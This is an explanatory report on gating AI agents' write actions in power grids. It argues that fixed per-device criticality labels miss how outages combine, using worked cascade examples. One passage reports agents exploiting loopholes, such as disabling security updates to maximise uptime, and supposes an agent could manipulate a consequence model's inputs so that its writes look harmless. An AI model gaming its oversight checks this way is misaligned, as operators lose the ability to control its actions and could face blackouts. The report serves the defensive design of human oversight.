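# Why per-device criticality labels mislead in tightly coupled infrastructure networks

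## How a power network spreads a failure, and what a criticality label is

A criticality label is a fixed rating, usually high, medium or low, that an operator or regulator gives to a piece of infrastructure equipment or its control system. The rating reflects the harm that the equipment's loss or misuse could do. Grid security standards in North America, for example, sort control systems into high, medium and low impact, and most fall in the low category. Labels help operators decide where to spend money on protection. They also offer an easy way to decide how closely to check an action, with one person's approval needed to change a low-rated device and two people's to change a high-rated one.

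An operator could use the same shortcut for AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent could change low-rated devices freely but would have to refer changes to all other devices to a person. Whether this is safe depends on the network, because a small local change stays local only in some networks. In an electricity grid, opening a single line changes the flow on many others within moments, and occasionally the disturbance grows until whole cities lose power.

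There are three broad ways to rate the risk of an action in a tightly coupled network. One is to rate it by the criticality label of the device it touches. Another is to rate its effect on the whole network at the time it is taken. A compromise keeps the device labels and adds limits that tighten or relax as conditions change. Power networks are the best place to test these approaches, because engineers have investigated their large failures in unusual detail.

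In this report, a device is a single piece of network equipment or its controller, such as a line breaker (the switch that connects or disconnects a line), a transformer or a router. A write is an action that changes the network, such as opening a breaker, altering a setpoint (the target value that a controller holds) or loading a configuration. A read, such as looking up a voltage, changes nothing. The operating state is the condition of the whole network at a given moment, including demand, generation, voltages and which equipment is out of service.

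### Power divides by physics

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 report on its official investigation, explains that operators cannot direct alternating current along a chosen path through a grid without control devices that are too expensive for general use. The current takes every available path from the generators to the customers, dividing among the paths in inverse proportion to each one's impedance, or total opposition to alternating current.

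For example, suppose a city uses 1,500 megawatts (MW), generates 500 MW itself and imports the other 1,000 MW over three parallel lines. Line A has an impedance of 1 unit, and lines B and C have 2 units each. Each line's share of the imports is the inverse of its impedance divided by the sum of all three inverses. Line A therefore carries 1 / (1 + ½ + ½), or half, which is 500 MW, and lines B and C carry 250 MW each.

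When the breaker on line A opens, the city still draws 1,000 MW from outside, so B and C carry 500 MW each. This shift happens without a command from any controller, and operators cannot prevent it. Electricity moves at close to the speed of light, so the extra flow reaches B and C long before anyone in a control room can read the alarm.

The extra flow matters because current heats an overhead line, making it expand and sag towards the ground. If it sags too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. Operators therefore hold each line below a limit, typically with one rating for normal conditions and a higher one for emergencies. Wind and air temperature also affect the heating, so the real margin on a line can shrink during an afternoon even while the flow stays constant. Operators usually relieve an overloaded line indirectly, by raising the output of some generators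 and lowering that of others, which takes time.

Generation must also match demand continuously. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value, 60 cycles per second in North America. Large deviations can damage turbines. If the frequency drops very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which engineers call load shedding.

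### Voltage and reactive power

Heat is only one way that losing a line harms its neighbours. Alternating-current equipment also needs reactive power, the part of the power that does no net work but builds up the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Too little reactive power lowers the voltage, and too much raises it. Generators and capacitor banks can supply reactive power.

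Transmission lines both produce and consume reactive power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, they are net producers at light load and heavy consumers at heavy load. The same line therefore tends to raise voltage on a quiet night and lower it on a busy afternoon. Under heavy load, reactive power reaches only a short distance, so a shortage in one district needs a source nearby. A generator of modest size can therefore be important because of its location.

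The reactive power a line consumes grows with the square of its current, so losing one line can raise the total consumed by the lines that remain. In the example above, suppose each line's consumption is its impedance multiplied by the square of its flow, ignoring any reactive power the lines produce. With all three lines in service, the total is 500,000 arbitrary units. With A open, B and C together consume 1,000,000, twice as much, although the city still receives 1,000 MW.

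If local sources cannot make up the difference, voltage falls, and past a certain point it collapses uncontrollably. Excess voltage is also dangerous because it can break through equipment insulation. Rising voltage was central to the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

### Protection relays

A protection relay automatically disconnects equipment when current, voltage or frequency passes a set threshold. Relays are needed because a short circuit can wreck a transformer or start a fire before a person could respond. Most relays use measurements taken at or near the equipment they protect, and many operate in a fraction of a second.

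This local design makes relays dependable, but it also lets them spread a failure. A relay that disconnects a badly overloaded line correctly protects that line, but the power the line was carrying shifts to other lines. That may be the worst thing that could happen to the network at that moment.

A write to a relay can also have consequences long after it is made. Engineers choose the relay's thresholds in advance, and changing a threshold is itself a write. The change may have no visible effect for months, until a heavy flow exceeds the new value and the relay disconnects a line that would otherwise have stayed in service.

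### The N-1 rule

Operators keep such failures rare by preparing for the next loss. Under the N-1 rule, they must run the grid so that if it lost its most important single generator or transmission facility, everything still in service would stay within its emergency ratings and stability limits. ("N" stands for all the elements in service, and "N-1" for all but one.) A few areas meet a stricter N-2 standard and can withstand two losses together. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gives as examples a densely populated city and lines that share a structure, where one lightning strike could disable both.

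Operators check the rule with contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen to flows and voltages if given elements were lost. They run it at every stage from years ahead to real time. For the three-line city, suppose that the emergency ratings are 700 MW for line A and 550 MW each for B and C. The loss of A would put 500 MW on each of the others, and the loss of B would put about 667 MW on A and 333 MW on C. These flows are all within the limits, so the lines are N-1 secure. If imports rose to 1,200 MW, the loss of A would put 600 MW on each remaining line, above their limit, so the network would no longer be N-1 secure even though no device in it had changed.

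The grid's central safety rule also applies again after each loss. Under the North American policy in force in 2003, operators had to identify the new worst contingencies immediately and return the system within 30 minutes to a condition in which it could survive the next one. Operators therefore recalculate which element is "most important" as conditions change, which complicates rating actions by fixed labels. It does not rule out such labels, because the worst single loss may well come from the same small group of devices most of the time.

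### A cascade, step by step

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure raises the stress that causes the next. The three-line city can have a cascade even if its relays are designed correctly.

On a hot afternoon, the city is importing 1,000 MW when the breaker on line A opens. Lines B and C go from 250 MW to 500 MW each, above their normal rating of, say, 400 MW but below their emergency rating of 550 MW. So far the network has survived, as the N-1 rule requires. The operators have half an hour to start more generation inside the city or reduce its demand. The two remaining lines are now drawing twice the reactive power, and voltage in the city has begun to sag.

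Twenty minutes later line B, running hot, sags into an untrimmed tree. The short circuit trips its relay, which disconnects the line. Line C now has to carry the full 1,000 MW, nearly double its emergency rating, and its relay disconnects it too.

The city is isolated from the wider grid, with 500 MW of generation and 1,500 MW of demand, so frequency drops steeply. If automatic load shedding cuts about 1,000 MW within seconds, a third of the city's demand stays supplied. If it cuts too little or too late, the generators disconnect to protect their turbines and the whole city loses power.

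Real grids have thousands of lines, so power has more paths to take when one fails. That usually helps, because each neighbouring line takes only a small part of the extra flow, but it also gives a disturbance more routes to spread. The 2003 blackout affected 61,800 MW of load in eight American states and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for four days.

The sequence does not depend on why the breaker on line A opened. The flows on B and C would have been the same whether lightning, a technician, or a software command had opened it.

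### Tight and loose coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of failures in high-risk technologies, the sociologist Charles Perrow described this kind of fragility as tight coupling. The parts of a tightly coupled system affect one another quickly, with little slack to absorb a fault, no time to stop and think, and few substitutes if something breaks. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay. For example, a university department can lose a lecturer for a week and rearrange the timetable without affecting the chemistry laboratory next door. Perrow argued that when a system is tightly coupled and its parts also interact in complicated and unexpected ways, serious accidents are a normal property of the system, however careful its staff.

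Electricity fits the description of tight coupling well because flows shift almost instantly and generation has to equal demand at every moment. When the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote its report in 2004, nobody could store electricity economically in large quantities. Large batteries have since added some slack, but they do not change how power divides among lines.

Grid engineers also loosen the coupling on purpose. Spare generation and transmission capacity provide what the Task Force calls a "cushion", which helps keep small problems from becoming big ones. Boundaries also help, because North America's three large grids are joined only by a few small direct-current links, whose flow operators can control. The 2003 blackout hit the northeastern part of the eastern grid, about a tenth of that grid's load, but did not affect the western and Texan grids.

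How tightly a grid is coupled in this sense changes from hour to hour, so a single measurement can't describe it. Losing one of the three lines into the city is a maintenance problem when they are lightly loaded, but when they are near their limits, it leaves operators half an hour to prevent a blackout.

### What AI agents do in control rooms today

In the clearest deployment on record, AI agents advise and human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a system, now in production, that his company, OATI, built with the California grid operator. Its agents analyse more than 500 requests a night to take equipment out of service the next day, in under eight minutes. They also monitor critical outages and answer questions about procedures. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is specific about the division of labour,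 and the advice affects writes even though people make the decisions. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) reports that utilities elsewhere use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that their inability to audit its outputs limits wider use. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption "remains limited in real-time autonomous control". Simpler kinds of AI already work closer to the machinery. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025), issued by nine security agencies from seven countries, notes that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing local loads or maintaining a known safe state. It places language models mostly in business networks, away from the controllers.

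Trials and research prototypes go further. In March 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, presented an alarm assistant that now suggests basic actions on a public demonstration site. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) also covers a study assistant whose agents run grid simulations once an engineer has approved the scope of work; one agent's listed tasks include checking how relays work together and updating their settings. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to propose which lines to open when a utility shuts off power to prevent wildfires, in a format that other software can verify. The agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) does act, but on a simulated network. It switches lines, changes generator setpoints and recalculates the flows,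 repeating this until it finds no violations or runs out of attempts. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes agents for industrial plants that work out corrective control actions after a fault, and leaves safety validation to separate tools. According to *Grid-Mind* (2026), language-model agents for power system operations "remain in an early stage of development". Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

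### Where the label comes in

Security agencies already advise operators to sort AI agents' work by risk. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national security agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The earlier guidance from CISA and its partners recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also lists cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" among the possible results of unreliable AI.

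Operators need a way to decide which writes are low-risk, and an agent may propose hundreds of them in a day. A criticality label is the easiest option because it already exists, an auditor can check it, and software can look it up instantly. It also doesn't depend on a model of the grid, so it still works when the model is wrong or the data are late.

Such a lookup leaves out the state of the network, as the three-line city shows. At night, with imports down to 400 MW, an agent could open the breaker on line A and leave 200 MW on each of the other lines. If B then failed, C would carry 400 MW, which is within its normal rating. On the hot afternoon, the same command leaves the city one fault away from a blackout, though the breaker's label is the same as at night.

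The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related weakness in computer permissions. If a system checks an agent's permission only once, at start-up, an old "allow" can remain in force after circumstances have changed. They worry that intruders will exploit the outdated permission, and they recommend checking permission at each request. In a power grid, a permission can become outdated without an intruder, because demand rises or a line goes out for repair.

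In one of their 46 recommendations, investigators of the 2003 blackout called for clearer criteria for identifying operationally critical facilities and better circulation of updated information about unplanned outages. The two are related because whether a facility is critical depends partly on what else is out of service.

This doesn't prove that labels are useless. An operator could give line A's breaker a high label based on its worst afternoon and accept some needless checks at night. The problem, if there is one, is with low labels. A low label would be a sound basis for letting an agent act alone if it meant that no write to the device could do serious harm in any operating state the network might reach. The dispute is whether anyone can establish that by looking at one device at a time.

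## The case for rating an action by the device it touches

A device label is safest to act on when it records the worst harm that losing or misusing the device could cause in any operating state. North American grid companies have rated their control systems under a mandatory standard, CIP-002, for almost two decades, and its criteria show how close the labels used in practice come to that ideal.

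### How CIP-002 assigns a label

CIP-002, a grid reliability standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), determines how much cyber security protection each control system needs. It does not govern which switching actions an operator may take, so using its labels to decide that would be a new application.

The latest version, NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), requires a company to assign a high, medium or low impact rating to the computer systems that run its control centres, substations, power plants, automatic protection schemes and equipment for restarting the grid after a blackout. At least every 15 months, the company must review the ratings and have a senior manager approve them.

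A computer system counts only if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes start when the failure or misuse takes effect. By that reading, a relay whose threshold someone altered in March would still count if a heavy flow first exceeded that threshold in August. A system that only plans next month's maintenance would probably not count, even though a bad plan could leave the grid weak. Companies can't discount the harm because a backup system exists, since, in NERC's words, "redundancy does not mitigate cyber security vulnerabilities".

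The rating measures only harm. Risk is traditionally calculated as threat times vulnerability times consequence. NERC's notes to version 5 of the standard set threat and vulnerability to 1, which assumes that every system is vulnerable and an attack is certain, so risk equals consequence. This suits AI agents fairly well, since a wrong command has the same effect on the grid whether an intruder or a faulty agent sends it.

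All high-impact systems are at control centres. These centres include those of reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide area, and those of balancing authorities that match at least 3,000 MW of generation to demand. For most kinds of medium-impact plant or substation, the control centres that run them are also high impact.

The main numerical criteria for medium impact are as follows. Reactive power is in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAR) and line voltage in kilovolts (kV).

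| Equipment | Threshold for medium impact | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant at one site | 1,500 MW or more | Partly the largest reserves that balancing authorities hold against a sudden loss |
| Reactive power equipment at one site, outside power plants | 1,000 MVAR or more | The drafters' judgement of a reasonable value |
| Transmission equipment at 500 kV or above | Always medium | Its role as the backbone of the grid |
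| Substation operating at 200 to 499 kV | Links to at least three other stations, and a line score above 3,000 | Average line loading at each voltage |
| Automatic load shedding under one control system | 300 MW or more | Version 1 of the standard, which the drafters later checked against regional rules |
| Transmission control centre (version 8) | Line score above 6,000 | Twice the substation threshold |

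A substation's line score is the sum of the points for each line connected to it. A line of 200 to 299 kV counts for 700 points and a line of 300 to 499 kV counts for 1,300. A substation with one 345 kV line and two 230 kV lines, each leading to a different station, scores 1,300 + 700 + 700, or 2,700, so it stays low impact unless another criterion applies. A third 230 kV line would raise the score to 3,400 and make it medium impact. Lines of 500 kV and above add no points because equipment at that voltage is already medium impact.

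The rule for power plants further limits medium impact to control systems that could, within 15 minutes, disrupt generating units that together produce 1,500 MW or more. If a plant had four 500 MW units and one shared control system, that system would therefore be medium impact. If each unit had separate controls, all four systems would be low impact under this criterion, although the plant would still produce 2,000 MW. In a formal interpretation of the rule, NERC confirmed that companies must assess each system individually. Whether several low-rated systems together pose a high risk is a separate question.

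Every other system the standard covers is low impact by default. Companies must identify each site that contains a low-impact system, but they don't have to list the systems themselves.

### From company lists to common criteria

Under the first versions of CIP-002, each company used its own method to list its critical assets. The standard then applied mainly to the computer systems essential to those assets. NERC narrowed this discretion in stages. Version 2, in 2009, removed the companies' right to rely on "reasonable business judgment". Version 4, which NERC's board approved in January 2011, added specific criteria for identifying critical assets.

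Version 5, adopted in 2012, introduced the three impact categories. It also brought in many systems that previously had no obligations, giving them a low rating and requiring some basic protections. NERC calls the criteria "bright-line", meaning that a measurable fact such as a line's voltage determines the category. Two companies with identical substations should now give them the same label, which the old lists could not ensure.

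The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, approved version 8 on 19 March 2026. One of the two main changes covered in FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) is a wider definition of a control centre, which now expressly includes the facilities of a company that owns transmission lines and can control them remotely at two or more locations. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2024) explains that the risk comes from access to a system that can operate the equipment, whether the owner has authority to act alone or only follows another company's instructions.

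The other change relaxes the rating of some smaller control centres. Under version 5, a control centre that did the work of a transmission operator was at least medium impact. Version 8 instead uses the line score, which gives 250 points to a line of 100 to 199 kV and 100 points to a line below 100 kV. A centre that controls eight 138 kV lines scores 2,000 and is low impact. A centre with a score between 6,000 and 12,000 can also exclude one connected group of lines below 300 kV from its score if the group mainly serves local customers. To qualify, the group must not have exported more than 75 megawatt-hours in any hour of the past year, except during declared energy emergencies.

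Companies will not use the new criteria for some time. Version 8 can't take effect before version 7, which FERC approved on the same day, and Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of version 7.

### Why most single devices are harmless

The best engineering argument for device labels comes from the N-1 rule. If a write can at worst put one device out of service, operators have already left room for the loss from a wrong write to one breaker, at peak load as well as at night. Even on the hot afternoon, the three-line city would keep its power if an agent opened line A by mistake.

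The N-1 rule protects the grid against the loss of even its most important device, so it can't explain why some devices deserve a higher label than others. The difference is how many devices one control system can affect. An operator at a control centre can open breakers across a region, and a shared plant controller can stop several generators at once. A fault in a load-shedding scheme could disconnect hundreds of megawatts of customers, or fail to disconnect them when frequency is falling. CIP-002 places the larger systems of each kind in its high and medium categories. Its low category is meant for the rest, which is mostly equipment whose loss the N-1 rule already covers.

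The 1,500 MW threshold has a similar basis. A balancing authority, or a group that shares reserves, must hold enough spare generation to cover its most severe single loss. NERC's drafters derived the threshold from the largest of these reserves across all regions. A plant below it is therefore no bigger than a loss that at least one authority or group already holds reserves to cover. The threshold is only a rough guide, because an area with smaller reserves could lose less than 1,500 MW and still run short until its neighbours helped.

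A write can also do more than remove a device. A wrong voltage setpoint could leave a generator running but make it draw reactive power away from a district that needs it. A wrong relay threshold could make the relay disconnect a healthy line during a fault elsewhere, so the grid would lose two elements at once. The N-1 rule also gives less protection in the half hour after a loss, when opening a breaker labeled low-criticality could be the second loss.

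The argument therefore works best when a write only switches one device and the grid is N-1 secure when the agent acts. A label can't show whether the grid is N-1 secure, but an operator can check that separately.

### Labels that store the result of a study

Some labels already depend on studies of the whole network. Planners and reliability coordinators study the grid to find its interconnection reliability operating limits, beyond which it could become unstable, split apart or suffer a cascade. Under CIP-002, if they identify a plant or substation as critical to working out one of these limits, its control systems are rated at least medium impact, whatever its size. The same applies to an automatic scheme whose failure would cause the grid to exceed such a limit, and to a generator that planners consider necessary to avoid a serious disturbance over a planning period of more than a year.

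Defenders of device labels can argue that a label accounts for more than the device in isolation. Engineers can run thousands of simulations in advance, under heavy and light load, and label each device by its worst result. In an emergency, an operator then gets much of the benefit of those simulations without having to run them. Relying on stored labels instead of new simulations loses little if the same devices stay critical from season to season.

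NERC field-tested the threshold for control centres on companies with line scores from 500 to 11,300, and found no reliability risk to the grid from any of them. According to FERC, 22 companies with scores on both sides of the 6,000 threshold showed no effect serious enough to justify a medium rating under a range of power-flow scenarios. This is good evidence for letting some small centres drop to low impact. It doesn't show that danger begins at 6,000, because the centres above the threshold passed as well. The drafters took that figure from the substation threshold and set it below the highest score they had tested, which is cautious.

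The stored results are not complete enough for a worst-case label. NERC's drafters used a plant's highest output over the previous 12 months and the highest demand that a load-shedding scheme could disconnect, partly to stop labels from changing with the seasons. But they used average loadings for lines, so a substation that scores 2,700 may carry much more power on a hot afternoon than its score reflects.

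The criterion for necessary generators also excludes units that must run only to deal with a brief emergency, and it would not usually cover a unit that supports voltage in one local area. Such a unit can be decisive on a day of heavy load. The drafters had a sensible reason to leave out short-term needs, since a company can't install and remove security equipment whenever a line goes out for repair. But an operator deciding whether to let an agent change that unit's voltage setpoint this afternoon doesn't have that constraint.

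### Cost, audits and emergencies

Fixed labels are also cheap to maintain. FERC estimated that version 8 would require two hours of extra paperwork, costing $194, from each of 1,573 companies in the first year and none after that. It estimated four hours each for another 100 companies. These figures exclude the protections that a higher label requires, which cost far more, but they show how little work it takes to apply a published threshold. A company that rated every write by its effect on the network would need an accurate model, live data and staff to maintain both.

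Auditors can check a label against a plant's rated output or a line's voltage, and regulators can penalise mistakes in proportion. Under CIP-002, a company with more than 100 high- and medium-impact systems commits a violation of the lowest severity if it has rated up to 5 per cent of them too low. Above 15 per cent, the violation is severe. It would be harder to penalise a company for a poor forecast of a particular command's effects, because any judgement of those effects would depend on the model and on data from that minute.

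A rule that nobody can reinterpret also helps in an emergency. An operator who needs to act quickly may be tempted to accept a favourable study or to assume that a line will soon return to service, but neither would change a 500 kV substation's label to low-impact. If the label requires a second person's approval, the operator still has to get it.

A drawback of this firmness is that companies change their behaviour to avoid an expensive label. Black-start generators can start without power from the grid, so they are essential for restoring supply after a blackout. Early drafts of version 5 rated them and the lines they would energise first as medium impact. One reliability coordinator had already reported that the wording of version 1 had reduced the number of black-start resources by 25 per cent. NERC's technical committees confirmed that owners were withdrawing them partly because of compliance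 costs. The drafters moved this equipment to low impact because they judged that the grid would be worse off with fewer generators, even if those generators were better protected.

That was a reasonable decision about security spending, but it means a low CIP-002 rating doesn't always indicate that little harm could follow. An operator who reused the ratings to decide what an AI agent may change would treat some equipment needed to recover from a blackout as unimportant.

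### Ratings in guidance for AI agents

Government guidance on AI uses similar shortcuts, though not the CIP-002 categories. The guidance on industrial equipment that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 groups AI uses by their level in the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies do not give each level a risk score, but their advice becomes stricter as AI gets closer to controlling equipment.

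They also separate passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. Their example of a passive system predicts when equipment will need maintenance and has read-only access to the data. Where possible, they prefer that operators send data out of the industrial network so the AI system has no permanent route back in. For systems that change control logic, they recommend safety thresholds and points at which a person can intervene. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments.

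Whether an action reads or writes is a sound first filter, since a read can't move a breaker. The Purdue level is a weaker guide to harm. One level 1 controller could be in a small rural substation, and an identical one could be in a substation that supplies a city. The level shows how directly an AI system can reach equipment, but not how much the rest of the grid depends on that equipment.

CISA and its partners list cascading failure as a possible result of unreliable AI. They also warn that adding AI to an industrial network creates new ways for the overall infrastructure to fail, and they ask operators to include these in their safety procedures. But they offer no method for estimating what a particular write would do to the network in its current operating state.

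The guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, comes closer to rating the action itself. It recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match. Its examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting a system and deleting critical records. It also recommends giving each agent a list of approved tools and separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so an agent that gathers information can't also act on it.

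These ratings can still become fixed labels. An operator might rate opening a breaker as moderate risk once and apply that rating for years. But reversibility in particular depends on the operating state. At night, an agent that wrongly opened line A could close it again with little harm. On the hot afternoon, it would have about twenty minutes to do so before line B sagged into the tree. After that, it could still close the breaker on line A, but the city might already have lost power.

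The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" for AI agents. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. They consider systems made up of AI models, people, software tools and hardware, and the cascades they describe spread mainly between agents. Their reasoning would apply equally well to a power grid, but they don't apply it to power flows or voltages.

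They recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval, which does favour fixed labels. They also warn that agents can find loopholes in their instructions, as when an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. If an agent's freedom to act depended on a forecast of network effects, and the agent could influence the forecast's inputs, it might learn to make the predicted effects look small. It could not influence a label based on line voltage in this way. Fixed labels would lose much of this advantage if a separate model predicted the consequences from inputs the agent could not influence, but that model would cost more to build and protect.

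Under Version 8, NERC rates a transmission owner's control centre by what its systems can operate, regardless of what its staff are permitted to do. This suggests a useful rule for agents as well. By the same logic, an agent that is meant only to give advice but holds credentials that can open breakers should have the same rating as the breakers.

An operator would still need a label for every device the agent could reach, and CIP-002 doesn't provide all of them. Companies don't have to list their low-impact systems individually, so software that checked the official records might find no entry for most of the equipment an agent would be likely to handle. If the software treated a missing entry as permission, the agent could act on a device simply because nobody had been required to list it.

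## The case for rating an action by its effect on the whole network

An operator can also rate a write with a consequence model, which estimates how the write would affect the whole network in its current operating state. The operator then only has to decide what would happen if an agent opened a breaker now, not whether the breaker is important in general.

Rating an action by its effect on the whole network takes more work than looking up a device's label. The argument for it is that harm comes from a combination of writes in a particular operating state, which a label on one device can't describe.

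### The condition that labels must meet

Let S be the set of writes in force at the same time, and let x be the operating state. The harm, C(S, x), is the demand in megawatts that the network would lose. S includes earlier writes that nobody has reversed, so if an agent opens one breaker in the morning and another in the afternoon, S contains both writes.

*Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) also defines the severity of a blackout as a function of a set of outages and the state of the system.

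A label gives each device a fixed number. High, medium and low are coarse versions of such numbers. Suppose an operator lets an agent act alone as long as the labels of everything it has changed add up to less than 100 MW. That rule protects the network only if the total never understates the harm. In symbols, the labels are safe only if

w(S) ≥ C(S, x)

for every set of writes S that the agent could make and every state x that the network could reach, where w(S) is the sum of the labels of the devices in S.

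The harm from a set of writes can change with the operating state and with which writes are combined. The sum of the device labels leaves out the state and counts each device separately. Many operators would not even add up the labels, but would check one device at a time and allow the write if its label was low. That is safe only if any number of low-rated devices could do little harm together.

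### Four lines into a city

Suppose four identical lines, each rated at 1,200 MW, supply a city that has no generation of its own. The city draws 3,300 MW at peak and 600 MW at night. With all four lines in service, each carries 825 MW at peak and 150 MW at night. A relay disconnects any line whose flow exceeds its rating.

| Lines the agent opens | Night, all four lines available | Peak, all four lines available | Peak, one line already out for repair |
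|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 MW on each remaining line; nothing lost | 1,100 MW on each; nothing lost | 1,650 MW on each; 3,300 MW lost |
| Two | 300 MW on each; nothing lost | 1,650 MW on each; 3,300 MW lost | 3,300 MW on the last line; 3,300 MW lost |
| Three | 600 MW on the last line; nothing lost | 3,300 MW on the last line; 3,300 MW lost | No line left; 3,300 MW lost |

At peak, the agent can open any one line without interrupting supply, but opening any second line blacks out the whole city, even though that line is identical to the first.

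The labels needed to satisfy the condition vary widely. At night, the city loses power only if the agent opens all four lines, so a label of 150 MW on each is enough. At peak, any two labels have to add up to 3,300 MW, so each of the identical lines needs a label of 1,650 MW. With one line out for repair at peak, opening a single line loses 3,300 MW, so each line needs a label of 3,300 MW. A fixed label has to cover the worst state, which makes it 22 times as high as it needs to be at night.

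Labels low enough to let the agent work freely at night are unsafe at peak. If the operator instead sets them for the worst case, all four lines are rated high. The agent would then need approval for every opening at any hour, and the person approving them couldn't tell from the labels which openings were harmless and which would be disastrous.

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in coalitional games, where players earn money by working together. A division of the money is stable only if every subgroup receives at least what it could earn by itself, and in some games no division of the actual earnings achieves this. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that would make such a game stable. The four-line city at peak has the same structure, with lines as players and lost demand as earnings. The labels must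 total at least 6,600 MW, but the city can lose only 3,300 MW, so the cost of stability is 3,300 MW.

A defender of labels could fairly object to the last column of the table, because competent operators would not leave the city drawing 3,300 MW through three lines. Under the N-1 rule, three lines rated at 1,200 MW each can supply only 2,400 MW, so operators would have to reduce demand or find another source within half an hour. But operators who apply the N-1 rule are already checking the operating state, so the label adds little to what they know.

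The example also favours the critics of labels because its lines are identical. In a less symmetrical network, worst-case labels might still separate a few critical lines from the rest, if the same lines stay critical as demand changes.

### Why the effects of single outages don't add up

Engineers use the line outage distribution factor to measure how an outage shifts power. The factor is the change in flow on one line divided by the flow another line carried before its outage. In the four-line city, the factor is 1/3 because the three remaining lines share the lost flow equally. Opening a line that carries 825 MW therefore adds 275 MW to each of the others.

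Engineers usually calculate these factors with DC power flow, which approximates an alternating-current grid with linear equations and leaves out reactive power and changes in voltage. In this approximation, the factor depends on the layout and impedances of the lines in service, so it is the same at night as at peak. But the line carries only 150 MW at night, so opening it adds 50 MW to each remaining line.

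Opening two lines at peak leaves each of the last two carrying 1,650 MW. An operator who added the separate effects of the two openings would predict only 825 + 275 + 275, or 1,375 MW. That sum is too low because the second line is already carrying 1,100 MW when it opens, and only two lines are left to share that power.

Kaiser, Strake and Witthaut (2019), in *Collective effects of link failures in linear flow networks*, set out the exact formula. Suppose lines 1 and 2 go out while carrying flows F₁ and F₂. Let L₁₂ be the factor for the effect on line 1 of losing line 2, and so on. The change in flow on line 3 is

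[L₃₁ (F₁ + L₁₂F₂) + L₃₂ (F₂ + L₂₁F₁)] / (1 − L₁₂L₂₁)

In the four-line city, every factor is 1/3 and both flows are 825 MW. The numerator is about 733 MW and the denominator is 8/9, so the flow rises by 825 MW to 1,650 MW. If the lines were rated at 1,500 MW, an operator who just added the two effects would approve opening both lines, which would black out the city.

The same error appears in less regular networks. Kaiser and his co-authors give an example with nine junctions and twelve links, in which the busiest link carries 0.5 units of power. Losing one particular link raises this to 0.57, and losing another raises it to 0.625. Adding the two increases would give about 0.7, but losing both links raises the flow to 1.0.

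Two outages can also do less harm than one. In another example, the highest flow in the network is 0.6 units after one failure and 0.52 after another, but only 0.5 after both. Opening a second line can therefore relieve a network that has just lost one. Adding up positive per-device labels would count that second opening as extra risk.

Some devices appear to have no effect until another one fails. *Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits* (Thacker, 2026) constructs a small network in which one line carries no power, so losing it changes nothing. Losing a second line leaves the flow on a third at 1.7 MW, because the idle line picks up the diverted power. When both are out, the flow on the third line rises to 30.0 MW. Ranking outages by their individual effect on the third line would put these two last, and a label based on single outages would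 give the idle line the lowest rating.

Such interactions are rare in large networks, which counts in favour of labels. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, tested every pair of lines in a model of the Polish grid. Most of the power from a lost line moved to its close neighbours, and most pairs of lines barely affected each other. Only 524 of about 5.3 million pairs, roughly one in 10,000, caused a new overload. In another version of the Polish grid that could survive the loss of any single line or transformer, Rezaei and his co-authors found 540 pairs that each blacked out at least 5 per cent of demand when both parts failed.

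An agent that opened two lines at random would therefore almost certainly avoid a dangerous pair. But an agent trying to clear one overload, or preparing several repairs in one district, would tend to switch lines that are close together, and those are the most likely to interact.

### How a consequence model checks a write

The first step is to establish the current operating state. According to *Real time grid management*, grid control systems collect measurements from the field every two to four seconds. These measurements are incomplete and some are wrong, so software uses state estimation to find the voltages and flows that best fit them.

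The consequence model then applies the proposed write to a copy of the estimated network and calculates the new flows. Distribution factors give a quick approximation for a line opening. A changed voltage setpoint requires a full AC calculation because DC power flow can't represent it. If a line would exceed its rating or a voltage would leave its permitted range, the operator can reject the write immediately.

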